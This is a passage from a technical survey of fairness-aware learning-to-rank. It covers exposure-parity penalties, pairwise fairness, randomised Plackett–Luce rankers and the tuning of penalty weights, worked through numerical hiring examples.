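Networks with the common ReLU activation do not strictly satisfy the second condition, because their output has kinks. The theorem also guarantees only that training approaches a point where the smoothed total loss is nearly flat. The exposure gap at that point could still be large if λ is small or the point is a poor local solution.

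In practice, the researchers also leave out the gradient of the switch ψ. They treat membership of the top K as fixed at each step, so the penalty adjusts exposure but does not directly reward moving an item across the threshold. The theorem covers the full algorithm, so it does not strictly apply to this simplified version.

The paper acknowledges that the method handles only two groups and needs a lot of tuning. It has six averaging rates, two learning rates and two smoothing parameters, in addition to λ and K. The extra computation is modest. Training on 20 million film ratings, with horror films as the protected group, took 127 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for DELTR and more than three days for the adversarial method of Zhu and colleagues.

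### Soft sorting and adaptive weights

A differentiable sorting network can estimate exposure at every position with the real logarithmic discount. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, use one to even out the exposure of sellers and brands in a recommender system. The network repeatedly compares neighbouring items, as a simple sorting algorithm does, but swaps them only partially. If the upper item leads by d, the share that changes places is

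½ − arctan(10d)/π

A score lead of 1 gives a 3% probability of a swap, and a lead of 0.1 gives 25%. In a list of two with a lead of 0.1, the upper item has an expected exposure of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.631 = 0.908, and the lower one 0.723. After many rounds of comparisons, the network gives a probability for every item at every position, from which the method calculates both exposure and a smooth NDCG. Scores as close as those of the six applicants are still a problem, because a lead of 0.01 gives a 47% probability of a swap.

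Li and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between the providers' actual shares of exposure and a target. They split this penalty into a part between groups of providers and a part within groups, and weight each separately. They add up exposure over all users, so the goal is pooled parity. Their groups are the 20% of providers with the most past exposure, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%, and each group's target is a third of the total. The target for an average provider in the middle group is therefore a third of that for one in either of the other groups. Targets proportional to group size, which the method also allows, would be closer to parity as defined here.

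Li and colleagues freeze the recommender and train a small add-on network that adjusts its scores. A platform can then change its fairness goal by retraining only the add-on.

Other methods reweight training examples instead of adding a penalty term. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes two, Ada2Fair (2024) and FairDual (2025). Ada2Fair gives more weight to interactions with little-known providers. FairDual adjusts the weights during training to help the worst-off groups, but this does not necessarily lead to equal exposure.

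Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, let the training algorithm adjust λ. In their ranking experiment, the designer sets a limit on the gap in softmax exposure between two groups. A common approach raises λ after each sample that exceeds the limit and lowers it after each one that does not, so noise in the samples builds up in the weight. Their method first calculates a provisional weight:

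provisional weight = max(0, stored weight + ρ × violation)

where the violation is the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, and ρ is a constant. The model trains with the provisional weight, but the stored weight moves only part of the way towards it. With a stored weight of 2, ρ = 10 and a violation of 0.1, the provisional weight is 3, and moving a fifth of the way gives a new stored weight of 2.2. Their convergence proof covers convex losses with linear constraints, which excludes neural rankers.

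### Penalties on pairs

Pairwise penalties compare two people or items at a time, which avoids the need to estimate ranks. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, developed one for a large recommender system at Google. Their goal was merit-based. When a user prefers an item from one group to an item from the other, the system should be equally likely to rank the preferred item higher, whichever group it belongs to.

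To learn users' preferences without position bias, the researchers ran a small experiment on live traffic. They picked two relevant items at random, showed them in random order in the second and third positions, and recorded which one the user clicked. For each pair with a click, they calculated the margin, the clicked item's score minus the other's. The penalty is the absolute correlation between the margin and the group of the clicked item.

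Suppose the clicked item belongs to the disadvantaged group in two pairs, with margins of 0.1 and −0.1, and to the other group in two pairs, with margins of 0.5 and 0.3. The correlation between margin and membership in the disadvantaged group is −0.89, so the penalty, its absolute value, is 0.89. The penalty would be 0 if the margins had the same average in both groups. Dividing all the scores by ten would not change the correlation, so training cannot reduce this penalty just by shrinking the scores.

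Equal average margins do not guarantee equal accuracy. If one group's margins are 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 and the other's are all 0.15, both average 0.15 and the correlation between group and margin is 0. But the model ranks the clicked item higher in only one of the first group's four pairs and in all four of the second's. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not provably achieve pairwise fairness, and chose it because it worked well in tests and was easy to use. It needs group labels only for the experimental pairs, which suited a system that knew the group of only a small percentage of its items.

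Narasimhan and colleagues object that the penalty has no adjustable weight, so the designer cannot control the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Adding one would be easy, but with many groups, each would need its own weight. They propose instead maximising the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, subject to a limit on the difference between groups, such as 0.01.

Narasimhan and colleagues' framework also includes pairwise statistical parity, which ignores the labels and corresponds to a PSP of 0. They suggest it for cases where raters cannot compare items from different groups. For example, a sports expert may rate sports videos reliably and a cooking expert may rate cooking shows reliably, but nobody can compare the two with much confidence. A designer could then trust the labels within each group and require parity only between groups.

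The order of two items still flips abruptly as their scores change, but it depends only on those two scores. Training works like a game between two players. One adjusts the model, using a smooth hinge function in place of the abrupt flip. The other raises the weight on any limit that the model breaks, based on the actual counts of pairs, so the model cannot satisfy a limit only in its smoothed form. The weights adjust automatically for any number of groups. The method also extends to continuous traits such as age, by comparing pairs in which the older person should rank higher with pairs in which the younger one should.

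Pairwise penalties weight every position equally, so they share PSP's drawback for recruiters. Most of these methods were also first designed for two groups. In *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich classify both DELTR and the method of Beutel and colleagues as suitable for a single trait with two values, although DELTR's designers say their penalty extends easily to several protected groups.

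The game between the two players may not converge to a single model. The result that Narasimhan and colleagues rely on guarantees only that the limits hold on average over a set of scoring functions, from which the system draws one at random. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) randomises the ranking itself and defines exposure as Singh and Joachims do.

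## Training rankers that randomise the order

A fixed order often cannot give two groups equal exposure, however good the scoring function is. With three men and three women, for example, the exposure gap is never below 0.060. Randomising the order removes this limit. Suppose the system tosses a coin for every search. On heads it shows man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, and on tails it swaps the groups and shows woman, man, man, man, woman, woman. The two gaps are equal and opposite, so the expected gap is zero.

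Mixing any order in equal parts with its mirror image has the same effect. The table compares three such mixtures for the six applicants, with each group's members in order of relevance.

| Orders, each shown half the time | Expected gap | Size of the gap in each list | Expected NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M M M W W W and W W W M M M | 0 | 0.319 | 0.9946 |
| M W W W M M and W M M M W W | 0 | 0.060 | 0.9956 |
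| M W W M W M and W M M W M W | 0 | 0.090 | 0.9958 |

The second mixture has the smallest gap in each list, but the third ranks better because the second-strongest man and woman always take places three and four. In the second, one group's weakest member comes fourth, ahead of the other group's second-strongest. The third mixture has the highest NDCG possible with an expected gap of zero. Its DCG is 0.4% below the ideal, the same loss that Singh and Joachims found in 2018 when they used a linear programme to find the best randomised ranking. The differences are tiny because the applicants are almost equally relevant, and even a complete shuffle has an expected NDCG of 0.992.

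Randomising the order also makes training easier. If the probabilities of the possible orders change smoothly with the scores, the expected exposure gap does too, so training doesn't need a smooth substitute for rank.

### The Plackett–Luce model

Most randomised rankers use the Plackett–Luce model, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce (1959) and the statistician Robin Plackett (1975). It fills the positions from the top, and at each one it draws from the items that remain, favouring high scores:

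P(order) = Π exp(score of the item at position k) / Σ exp(scores of the items not yet placed)

The product runs over the positions k. Its first factor is the top-one probability that DELTR uses, and each later factor applies the same rule to the items not yet ranked.

Take the two men and two women from the DELTR example, with scores of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the sorted order has a probability of

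4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 0.133

The other 23 orders share the remaining probability. Averaged over all 24 orders, the men's exposure is 0.709 and the women's is 0.572, a gap of −0.137, compared with −0.350 for the sorted list. Expected NDCG falls from 1 to 0.905. The model therefore narrows the gap and lowers ranking quality even without a parity penalty.

The system can sample an order with one sort. For each item, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln u), called Gumbel noise, to the score. It then sorts the items by their totals, highest first. If the draws for the four people are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the noise is −0.19, 0.37, 2.25 and 0.67, and the totals are 1.20, 1.47, 2.94 and 0.67. The first woman comes first, followed by the second man, the first man and the second woman.

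The scale of the scores sets the amount of randomness. With scores from 0.82 down to 0.77, the most relevant of the six applicants comes first in 17.1% of lists and the least relevant in 16.3%, which is almost a pure shuffle. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the most relevant applicant's share to 63%. Training can therefore close an exposure gap by bringing all the scores closer together. The same change can reduce DELTR's penalty without altering the order people see. In a ranker that randomises the order, it does equalise exposure, but only by ignoring relevance.

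### Fair-PG-Rank

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, trained a Plackett–Luce ranker with a fairness penalty. Their method, Fair-PG-Rank, maximises

average over queries of [U − λD]

where U is the expected NDCG of the randomised ranking and D is its disparity, a measure of unequal exposure. They start from a limit on the average disparity, which a multiplier λ turns into a penalty. To avoid solving for λ, they pick a value, train, and then see what disparity results.

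A list of ten has 3.6 million possible orders, so computing U exactly is impractical. Fair-PG-Rank estimates its gradient from sampled rankings with a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

gradient of U = average over sampled orders of [NDCG(order) × gradient of ln P(order)]

For each query, the method scores the candidates, samples several orders (10 on web search data and 25 on credit data), and updates the model to make each sampled order more probable in proportion to its NDCG.

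These estimates are noisy. Suppose a list has one relevant and one irrelevant candidate with equal scores. NDCG is 1 if the relevant one comes first and 0.631 otherwise. Raising the relevant candidate's score increases ln P of the better order at a rate of 0.5 and reduces ln P of the other at the same rate. One sampled order therefore gives an estimate of either 0.5 or −0.315. The two are equally likely, so half of the updates lower the relevant candidate's score, although the true gradient is the average of the two estimates, 0.092.

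Singh and Joachims reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, the query's average NDCG. Here the baseline is 0.815, so the two estimates become 0.185 × 0.5 and −0.185 × −0.5, both 0.092. Some noise remains in longer lists. They can also add a bonus for spread-out probabilities, which keeps the ranker from settling on one fixed order too early.

Without any penalty, the method ranks about as well as conventional ones. On web search data from Yahoo, a linear model trained this way reached an NDCG@10 of 0.761, compared with 0.759 for a standard linear ranker. A small neural network trained this way reached 0.771, below the 0.790 of a method based on decision trees.

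**From merit to parity.** The group disparity in Fair-PG-Rank is based on merit:

D = max(0, exposure of A / merit of A − exposure of B / merit of B)

A is the group with the higher average merit, and the exposures are group averages. The penalty applies only when A gets more than its proportional share of exposure, because maximising NDCG already pushes exposure towards A.

If we set everyone's merit to 1, the difference inside the formula becomes the plain exposure gap, so the goal becomes parity. But neither group then has higher merit, and the method's two descriptions give different results. The main text multiplies the exposure gap by the sign of the merit difference, which is now zero, so the penalty disappears. The appendix treats the first group as A, so the penalty is zero whenever the second group gets more exposure. A designer who wants parity should use the absolute or squared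 gap instead.

Squaring the gap brings back the sampling bias that KSO-RED reduces with moving averages. In a complete shuffle of three men and three women, the expected gap is zero, but the average gap over 25 sampled lists has a standard deviation of 0.039, so its square is positive on average. Estimating the gap and its gradient from separate samples removes the bias in the gradient.

Singh and Joachims tested the effect of the fairness penalty on artificial data with two features that add up to a candidate's relevance. For the minority group, about a fifth of the candidates, they set the second feature to zero, as if nobody had recorded it. As the penalty's weight λ rose, the model relied increasingly on the first feature, which is equally informative for both groups, and its rankings became more random. Relying on the first feature removes a source of bias, but the added randomness only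 weakens the ordering by relevance.

### Faster gradient estimates

The basic estimate gives every placement credit for the quality of the whole list. If a sampled list scores well only because of its first item, the update also makes the placements below it more probable. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) corrects this by crediting each placement only with the relevance at that position and below.

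The PL-Rank algorithms use the Plackett–Luce formula to estimate the gradient directly, without a general-purpose gradient program. The second version, PL-Rank-2, also gives each item credit based on its probability of being chosen at each position, so a relevant item can gain even if it appears in none of the sampled lists.

On three public web search datasets, the basic estimate needed about 1,000 sampled rankings per query to approach its best performance, and crediting placements separately reduced that to about 100. With only 10 samples, PL-Rank-2 outperformed the other methods on two of the datasets. After 200 minutes of training on the dataset with the longest lists, PL-Rank-2 reached a DCG@5 of 19.38, compared with 18.75 for the basic estimate.

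PL-Rank can also handle fairness terms, by replacing each item's relevance with the rate at which the objective rises with that item's exposure. With a penalty of λ times the squared exposure gap, this raises the relevance of items in the group with less exposure and lowers it for the other group. For example, if the women's expected exposure is 0.3 below the men's, λ is 0.1, and each group has three members, every woman's relevance goes up by 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02 and every man's goes down by 0.02. Woman 1's relevance rises from 0.79 to 0.81, and Man 3's falls from 0.80 to 0.78. The adjustment is recalculated at each training step and shrinks as the gap closes.

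Oosterhuis tested a merit-based fairness measure, not parity, and estimated exposure from 1,000 sampled rankings. All the methods reduced the disparity, but the PL-Rank algorithms did so only slightly faster than the method that credits placements separately.

PL-Rank-2's running time grows with the number of items multiplied by the number of ranked positions. This is a problem for parity because exposure depends on every position that people read. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling*, reorganised the calculation so that it takes little longer than sorting the list. With 100 ranked positions and 100 samples per query, one pass through the dataset with the longest lists took 1.7 minutes instead of 27. *Estimating the Hessian Matrix of Ranking Objectives for Stochastic Learning to Rank* (2024) adds estimates of second derivatives, so designers can also train gradient-boosted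 decision trees as randomised rankers.

### Training against the worst plausible labels

Fair-PG-Rank and PL-Rank take the relevance labels as given. *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes the labels are noisy, and trains the ranker to do well on the least favourable labels consistent with the data.

Training is a game between two players. The ranker chooses a table giving each candidate's probability of landing in each position, with every row and column adding up to 1. The adversary chooses each candidate's probability of being relevant and aims to make the expected DCG as low as possible. It cannot set all of these probabilities to zero, because they must reproduce each feature's total among the relevant candidates in the training data. If the relevant applicants in that data have 600 years of experience in total, the expected total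 under the adversary's probabilities must also be 600. The ranker therefore cannot exploit accidental patterns in individual labels.

Training against an adversary protects against noise but not against consistent bias. If employers systematically underrated women, the feature totals contain that error and the adversary has to reproduce it, so the parity penalty has to counteract the bias.

The penalty adds λ times a group-dependent amount to each candidate's estimated relevance, much like the adjustment in PL-Rank. Memarrast and colleagues give more weight to the exposure of the more relevant members of each group, which helps preserve ranking quality. They therefore equalise a weighted average of exposure in training but report the gap between unweighted averages.

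For new candidates, the method solves the game again without labels but with the fairness term, so it needs to know each candidate's group. In hiring, that brings back the legal risk of treating otherwise identical applicants differently. The method then converts the table of probabilities into the single best-matching order. The final ranking is therefore not random, so with three men and three women its gap is again at least 0.060. Memarrast and colleagues note that a system could instead split the table into a mixture of fixed orders and draw one for each search.

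### Parity on average or in every list

Parity in expectation does not guarantee that a particular recruiter sees a balanced list. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that picks one of two groups by a coin toss and shows its ten best candidates. Each group fills five of the ten places on average, but every list leaves one group out. The first mixture in the table at the start of this section is a milder case of the same problem.

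Ordinary sampling produces less extreme lists, but they still vary a lot. If a fair coin toss decided whether each of ten places went to a woman or a man, the number of women would have a standard deviation of 1.6, and about one list in nine would have eight or more people from the same group.

One argument for randomising is that a fixed order can itself be unfair. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, consider two people in the same group whose estimated relevance differs only slightly. Any fixed order that follows the scores puts the same person lower in every search, even if the difference is an estimation error. Only randomising can give the two similar exposure.

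Average exposure matters when many people run the same search. If 500 recruiters look for a software engineer in the same week, each sees a separately drawn ranking, and the applicants receive roughly their expected exposure. When one recruiter is filling a single vacancy, only one ranking is drawn, so an applicant placed last gains nothing from the other rankings that could have been drawn.

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) draw the same distinction between long and short sessions in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, a paper mainly about the limits of scoring functions. They choose short sessions and measure the size of the gap in each sampled list before averaging. Their gap counts relevance times discount, but measuring list by list has the same consequence for exposure. A complete shuffle of the six applicants has an expected gap of zero, but its average gap measured this way is 0.180.

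Randomising has no advantage when the penalty averages the size of the gap in each list. The quality and unfairness of a mixture are then both averages over its lists, so at least one of those lists does as well as the mixture on the penalised objective. The fixed order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man has a gap of 0.060 and an NDCG of 0.997. Mixing it with its mirror image leaves the average size of the gap at 0.060 and lowers NDCG to 0.996. Designers should therefore decide whether the gap in each list matters, or only the average gap across lists, before they choose a randomised ranker.

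### Requiring balance in every sampled list

Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum number of top-k places for each group, and maximise expected relevance over only the lists that meet these limits. A plain Plackett–Luce model cannot guarantee that its lists meet them, because it gives every possible order some probability. Sampling from it and discarding the lists that break the limits is slow when there are many groups. For example, if each of ten places went at random to one of five groups, only about one list in 86 would have exactly two people from each.

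Their Group-Fair Plackett–Luce model builds each list in two steps:

1. It draws the number of places for each group, with every allowed combination equally likely, and shuffles those places over the top k. This step comes from *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022).
2. It fills each group's places by Plackett–Luce sampling among that group's members only.

The first step does not use the scores, so training needs only the gradient within each group, which PL-Rank provides. As a result, the model never compares candidates across groups. This suits a designer who trusts the labels within each group but not between groups, as in the pairwise approach of Narasimhan and colleagues, but it loses useful information if the designer trusts the labels throughout. The limits replace the penalty, so there is no penalty weight to tune.

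Training with this guarantee took 12 to 51 times as long as with PL-Rank alone in four experiments on films, credit applicants and mortgage applicants. On the credit data, it took 50 minutes instead of one. The model also needs each person's group to assign places, which is closer to a quota than to a penalty that acts only in training.

Limits on how many places each group gets do not equalise exposure within a list. If the top six must contain three men and three women, all 20 possible arrangements by gender meet this limit, including the one with all three men above the women. The shuffle in the first step makes these arrangements equally likely, so the expected exposure gap is zero, but the average absolute gap is 0.180.

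*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* applies finer group limits, set for successive blocks of positions, and adds a minimum probability that each individual appears in a given block. It chooses lists using known relevance scores and does not train a model. With two groups, blocks of two positions and the usual discount, its expected DCG is provably at least 81% of the best possible under the same rules. In experiments, its ranking quality was at most 6% lower than that of methods that did not guarantee both group and individual fairness.

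For the six applicants, blocks of two would put one man and one woman in each successive pair of positions. If a coin toss decides who goes first in each pair, the expected gap is zero and expected NDCG is 0.9958, the highest possible at parity. The gap in any single list is between 0.090 and 0.156, compared with 0.319 when all the men come first.

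## Setting the weight of the penalty

Nearly every method that adds a parity penalty leaves the designer to choose the penalty weight λ. The simplest objective to work through by hand is

NDCG − λ × |exposure gap|

### One weight, two jobs

The table compares three possible orders for two jobs, each with three male and three female applicants. The first job is the software job from earlier, where relevance runs from 0.82 for the strongest man to 0.77 for the weakest woman. In the second job, the men's relevances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the women's are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

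| Order | Exposure gap | NDCG, first job | NDCG, second job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M M M W W W | 0.319 | 1 | 1 |
| M W M W M W | 0.156 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| M W W W M M | 0.060 | 0.997 | 0.897 |

For the first job, alternating men and women lowers NDCG by 0.0016 and narrows the gap by 0.163, so it scores higher than the relevance order once λ exceeds 0.0016 / 0.163, or about 0.010. The third order lowers NDCG by another 0.0018 and narrows the gap by a further 0.096, so it scores higher than the alternating order once λ exceeds about 0.019. For the second job, the same two thresholds for λ are about 0.35 and 0.47.

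With λ = 0.1, the first employer therefore sees the order with the smallest gap, while the second still sees all the men first.

A single swap shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a man changes places with a less relevant woman below him, and the discounts of their two positions differ by d. DCG falls by d times the difference in their relevance. The men's average exposure falls by d/n₁ and the women's rises by d/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The discount difference d appears in both the cost and the benefit, so it cancels. As long as the men are still ahead afterwards, the swap pays when

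λ > (difference in relevance) / (ideal DCG × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

For the first job, the closest man and woman differ by 0.01 in relevance, and the threshold is 0.0057. For the second job, they differ by 0.4, and the threshold is 0.30. The ranking quality lost to parity depends on the gap in relevance between the groups, not on how far apart the swapped people are in the list.

If the man and woman are equally relevant, the threshold is zero. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) illustrates this with a merit-based measure. It found that when many items tie on relevance, showing several of the equally good orders in turn removes much of the unfairness without lowering ranking quality.

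The formula also depends on the length of the list. If 100 applicants, half of them women, were as closely matched as those for the first job, λ would have to be about 2.6 times as large to justify the same swap.

A designer usually sets one λ for the whole dataset, so the penalty produces parity where it lowers NDCG least. With both jobs in the data, λ = 0.1 lowers the average gap from 0.319 to 0.190 and average NDCG only to 0.998, but the women who applied for the second job gain nothing.

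Real systems show the same dependence on the data. *FACTER* (2025), a method for recommenders built on language models, tested the same weights on film ratings and Amazon data. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.7 cut fairness violations on the film data from 18 to 2 and lowered NDCG by 6%. On the Amazon data, the same increase cut violations from 41 to 17 and hardly changed NDCG. A weight from a published paper is therefore little more than a starting point for a different dataset.

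### Terms on different scales

The size of λ also depends on the scales of the two terms. NDCG never exceeds 1, but a penalty can be very small or very large. DELTR uses weights of 20,000 and more, and *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* varied its weight from 0 to about a billion. In a catalogue of 20,000 films, the average softmax exposure is 0.00005, and a gap of that size squared is 0.0000000025, so a weight in the billions can be reasonable.

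The penalty can also be much larger than NDCG. *Equity vs. Equality* (Tu, Su et al., 2026) measured unfairness by squared differences in what sellers gain from exposure and sales. On data about musical instruments, sorting by relevance gave an unfairness of about 138,000, and the paper's best method reduced it to 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1, NDCG would barely affect the objective until almost all of that unfairness was gone.

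Dividing the penalty by its value for the unpenalised ranker makes λ easier to interpret, because λ = 0.05 then means that closing the whole gap counts as much as a 0.05 gain in the quality measure. λ still needs tuning, since the quality lost by closing the gap varies with the data.

### Sweeping the weight

Practitioners usually train the ranker several times with different weights and compare the results on validation data, a set of queries kept out of training. The weights should be spaced by a constant factor, as in 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because the useful range is often narrow and hard to guess. Li and colleagues fixed the fairness terms and varied the weight on accuracy from 0.000001 to 0.1. Below 0.0001 the fairness terms dominated, and from 0.01 upwards the add-on network left the original scores almost unchanged. They recommend the range from 0.0001 to 0.001, which an evenly spaced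 grid from 0 to 0.1 would probably miss.

A sensible sweep starts at λ = 0 and raises λ until the gap stops changing. A second, finer sweep then covers the interval where most of the change happened. Each added penalty multiplies the number of configurations to test. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) tried ten values for each of its two fairness weights, for a total of 100 configurations. NDCG was highest with one weight at 0.01 and the other at 0, and fell by roughly 5–10% at high settings.

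Plotting ranking quality against the gap for every trained model gives the trade-off curve. The designer can ignore any model that another one beats on both counts, and the remaining points form the Pareto frontier. A larger λ does not always bring more parity, so the points may not line up in order of λ. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) penalised unfairness with an adversary, and a weight of 0.001 reduced overall utility by only 2.1%. At 0.1, training became unstable, and both fairness scores and accuracy got worse.

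### A quality floor or a fairness ceiling

One way to pick a point on the curve is to set a floor on ranking quality and take the fairest model that meets it. *The Attention Market* (2026) tuned all its methods to keep at least 99% of the original ranker's NDCG and then compared their fairness. A 99% floor allows even the order with the smallest gap for the first job above, but only the relevance order for the second, so a floor that sounds strict but reasonable can rule out any correction.

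The floor is also somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to repeat the choice at a second level. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* did this on data from the game platform Steam. The leading methods stayed the same when the NDCG target was lower, but the order of the lower-ranked methods depended on whether the measure emphasised sellers with very little exposure or a great deal.

The other way is to set a limit on unfairness and take the best ranking that meets it. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest this when a limit already exists, such as the four-fifths rule. The EEOC voted in December 2026 to drop that rule, but an employer can still adopt it as a target. To apply the limit, the designer looks for the smallest penalty weight that meets it on validation data.

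The designer should check the ceiling using the measure it is written in. Suppose the first employer interviews the top four and wants selection rates within four-fifths of each other. The relevance order fails because it selects only one woman, and the order with the smallest exposure gap fails because it selects all three women and only one man. Only the alternating order passes, with two of each, so among these three orders λ must be between 0.010 and 0.019. Raising λ further as a precaution would break the rule in the other direction.

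A single score that combines fairness and relevance still requires choosing a weight. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) scores a recommender by its distance from the Pareto frontier, but the score has its own trade-off weight.

### Luck in the training run

Two training runs with the same λ can give different rankings, because the initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random. Tu and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the standard deviation of the lowest unfairness their best variant reached was 6% to 13% of the mean, depending on the dataset. Differences of that size can easily change which of two neighbouring values of λ looks better.

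Konstantinov and Lampert used ten random seeds on their web data and five-fold cross-validation on their smaller scholarly data. They counted a penalised ranker as significantly worse than the unpenalised one only if the gap in average quality exceeded the sum of the two error margins. This sensibly guards against reading too much into noise, but it also means that larger losses go uncounted in noisier experiments. If each margin is 0.01, a loss of 0.019 does not count as significant.

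They then reported both the best and the average reduction in unfairness over all the weights that passed this test. On the scholarly data, their own method reduced unfairness by 39% at best and 27% on average. The re-ranking method FA\*IR reduced it by 41% at best but increased it by 1% on average. FA\*IR was designed for a different fairness measure, which puts it at a disadvantage here. Still, the difference between its two figures shows how much a single well-chosen setting can overstate a method's performance. Tu and colleagues plot the highest NDCG reached under each ceiling on unfairness. Such a curve never falls as the ceiling is relaxed, so it can't show erratic behaviour.

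Choosing the best of many runs also makes the validation result too optimistic. If the limit on the gap is 0.05 and the estimate is uncertain by 0.02, a model with a validation gap of 0.049 has nearly an even chance of exceeding the limit on new queries. The designer should aim for a gap somewhat below the limit and measure the chosen model again on a test set that was not used to choose it.

### Penalty or constraint

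A penalty weight sets how much ranking quality to trade for each unit of reduction in the exposure gap, but it doesn't limit the gap that remains. A constraint does set a limit, for example by requiring the highest possible NDCG with an exposure gap of at most 0.05. Researchers often start with a constraint but train with a penalty. Memarrast and colleagues define a fair ranking as one with exactly equal exposure, but their training objective replaces that requirement with a penalty weighted by a chosen λ.

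Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. In one experiment, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the training algorithm adjust the weight, using the same 20 values to set the speed of adjustment. Fifteen of these hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Ramirez et al. acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment mainly shows how much easier the speed is to tune than the weight.

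They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability. Lowering λ relaxes a fairness requirement but looks like routine tuning, while raising a stated limit from 0.05 to 0.10 is a visible decision that an auditor can question. In hiring, this seems to me at least as important as the optimisation argument, because applicants and regulators never see λ.

Ramirez and colleagues also give reasons for using a penalty. If parity is a preference with no natural threshold, a hard limit draws a sharper line than the problem justifies. A penalty fits into ordinary training code, whereas adjustable weights can oscillate, especially when small batches give noisy estimates of the gap. A constraint met in training can also fail on new data, though the same is true of a penalty.

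### Orders that no weight selects

A weighted sum can miss good rankings. For the second job, keeping each group in order of relevance leaves 20 ways to arrange the men and women. Ten of these are on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other arrangement has both a higher NDCG and a smaller gap. As λ rises, the objective selects only five of them. Four more tie for best at one exact value of λ, which a sweep would almost certainly miss. The last, M M W W W M, is not the best at any λ.

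Suppose the employer sets a ceiling of 0.23 on the gap. Of the fixed orders that meet it, M M W W W M has the highest NDCG, 0.966, with a gap of 0.223. But no value of λ makes the objective select this order. With λ just below 0.376, it selects M M W M W W, whose gap of 0.273 exceeds the ceiling. Just above 0.376, it selects the alternating order, which has a gap of 0.156 but an NDCG of only 0.942. The objective skips M M W W W M because it is a weighted sum, and on a plot of NDCG against the gap, that order lies below the straight line joining the other two.

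Adjusting λ automatically would not help in this case. The weight would rise while the gap was too large and fall once it was small enough, so the ranker would swing between the two neighbouring orders. Choosing directly among the fixed orders that meet the ceiling finds M M W W W M, but this is practical only for short lists.

Randomising the order removes the dent. Showing M M W M W W 57% of the time and the alternating order otherwise gives an expected gap of 0.223 and an expected NDCG of 0.967. In general, the exposures that randomised rankings can achieve form a convex set. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* that varying the weight then recovers the whole frontier.

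The form of the penalty still affects how the gap closes as λ rises. For the first job, the best randomised ranking under an absolute penalty has an expected gap of 0.156 when λ is just below 0.017 and no expected gap when λ is just above it. A squared penalty closes the gap gradually, leaving about 0.0085/λ once λ is above 0.054. A weight of 0.17 would therefore leave a gap of 0.05.

### Automatic weights and whole curves

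Some of the exposure methods described earlier adjust λ during training. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) does the same with a gap measured on separate development data, to reduce gender gaps in software that recognises emotion in speech:

new λ = λ + η × (gap on development data − tolerance)

The rule keeps λ between zero and a maximum, and η sets how fast λ changes. If λ is 0.10, η is 0.5, the gap is 0.16 and the tolerance is 0.05, the new λ is 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.16 − 0.05) = 0.155. The rule lets the model learn its main task before the fairness penalty grows. But the development data now influence training, so the designer needs separate data to check the outcome.

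*FAIDER* (2026) applies a similar idea to recommenders built on language models. It penalises unfair items while the model generates recommendations, and adjusts λ to reach a specified rate of fairness violations. As the fixed weight increased from 0 to 4, disparity fell steadily and NDCG dropped more steeply at the higher weights.

Other methods return several points on the curve from one training run. Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, train a shared model with five small add-on networks, one for each level of fairness, so the operator can pick a level after training. They set the five weights automatically. They seek parity between groups of users, whose recommendations should be similar, but the same design could in principle serve groups of ranked people. From the first level to the fifth, disparity fell from 0.271 to 0.189 and NDCG@10 from 0.202 to 0.191.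 Without the automatic weights, disparity was almost the same at every level, between 0.278 and 0.283.

Training took about a fifth as many passes through the data as retraining rival methods for each level, but each pass took about twice as long as the fastest rival's. The levels don't specify amounts of disparity, so an operator with a disparity ceiling of, say, 0.20 still has to measure the disparity at each level.

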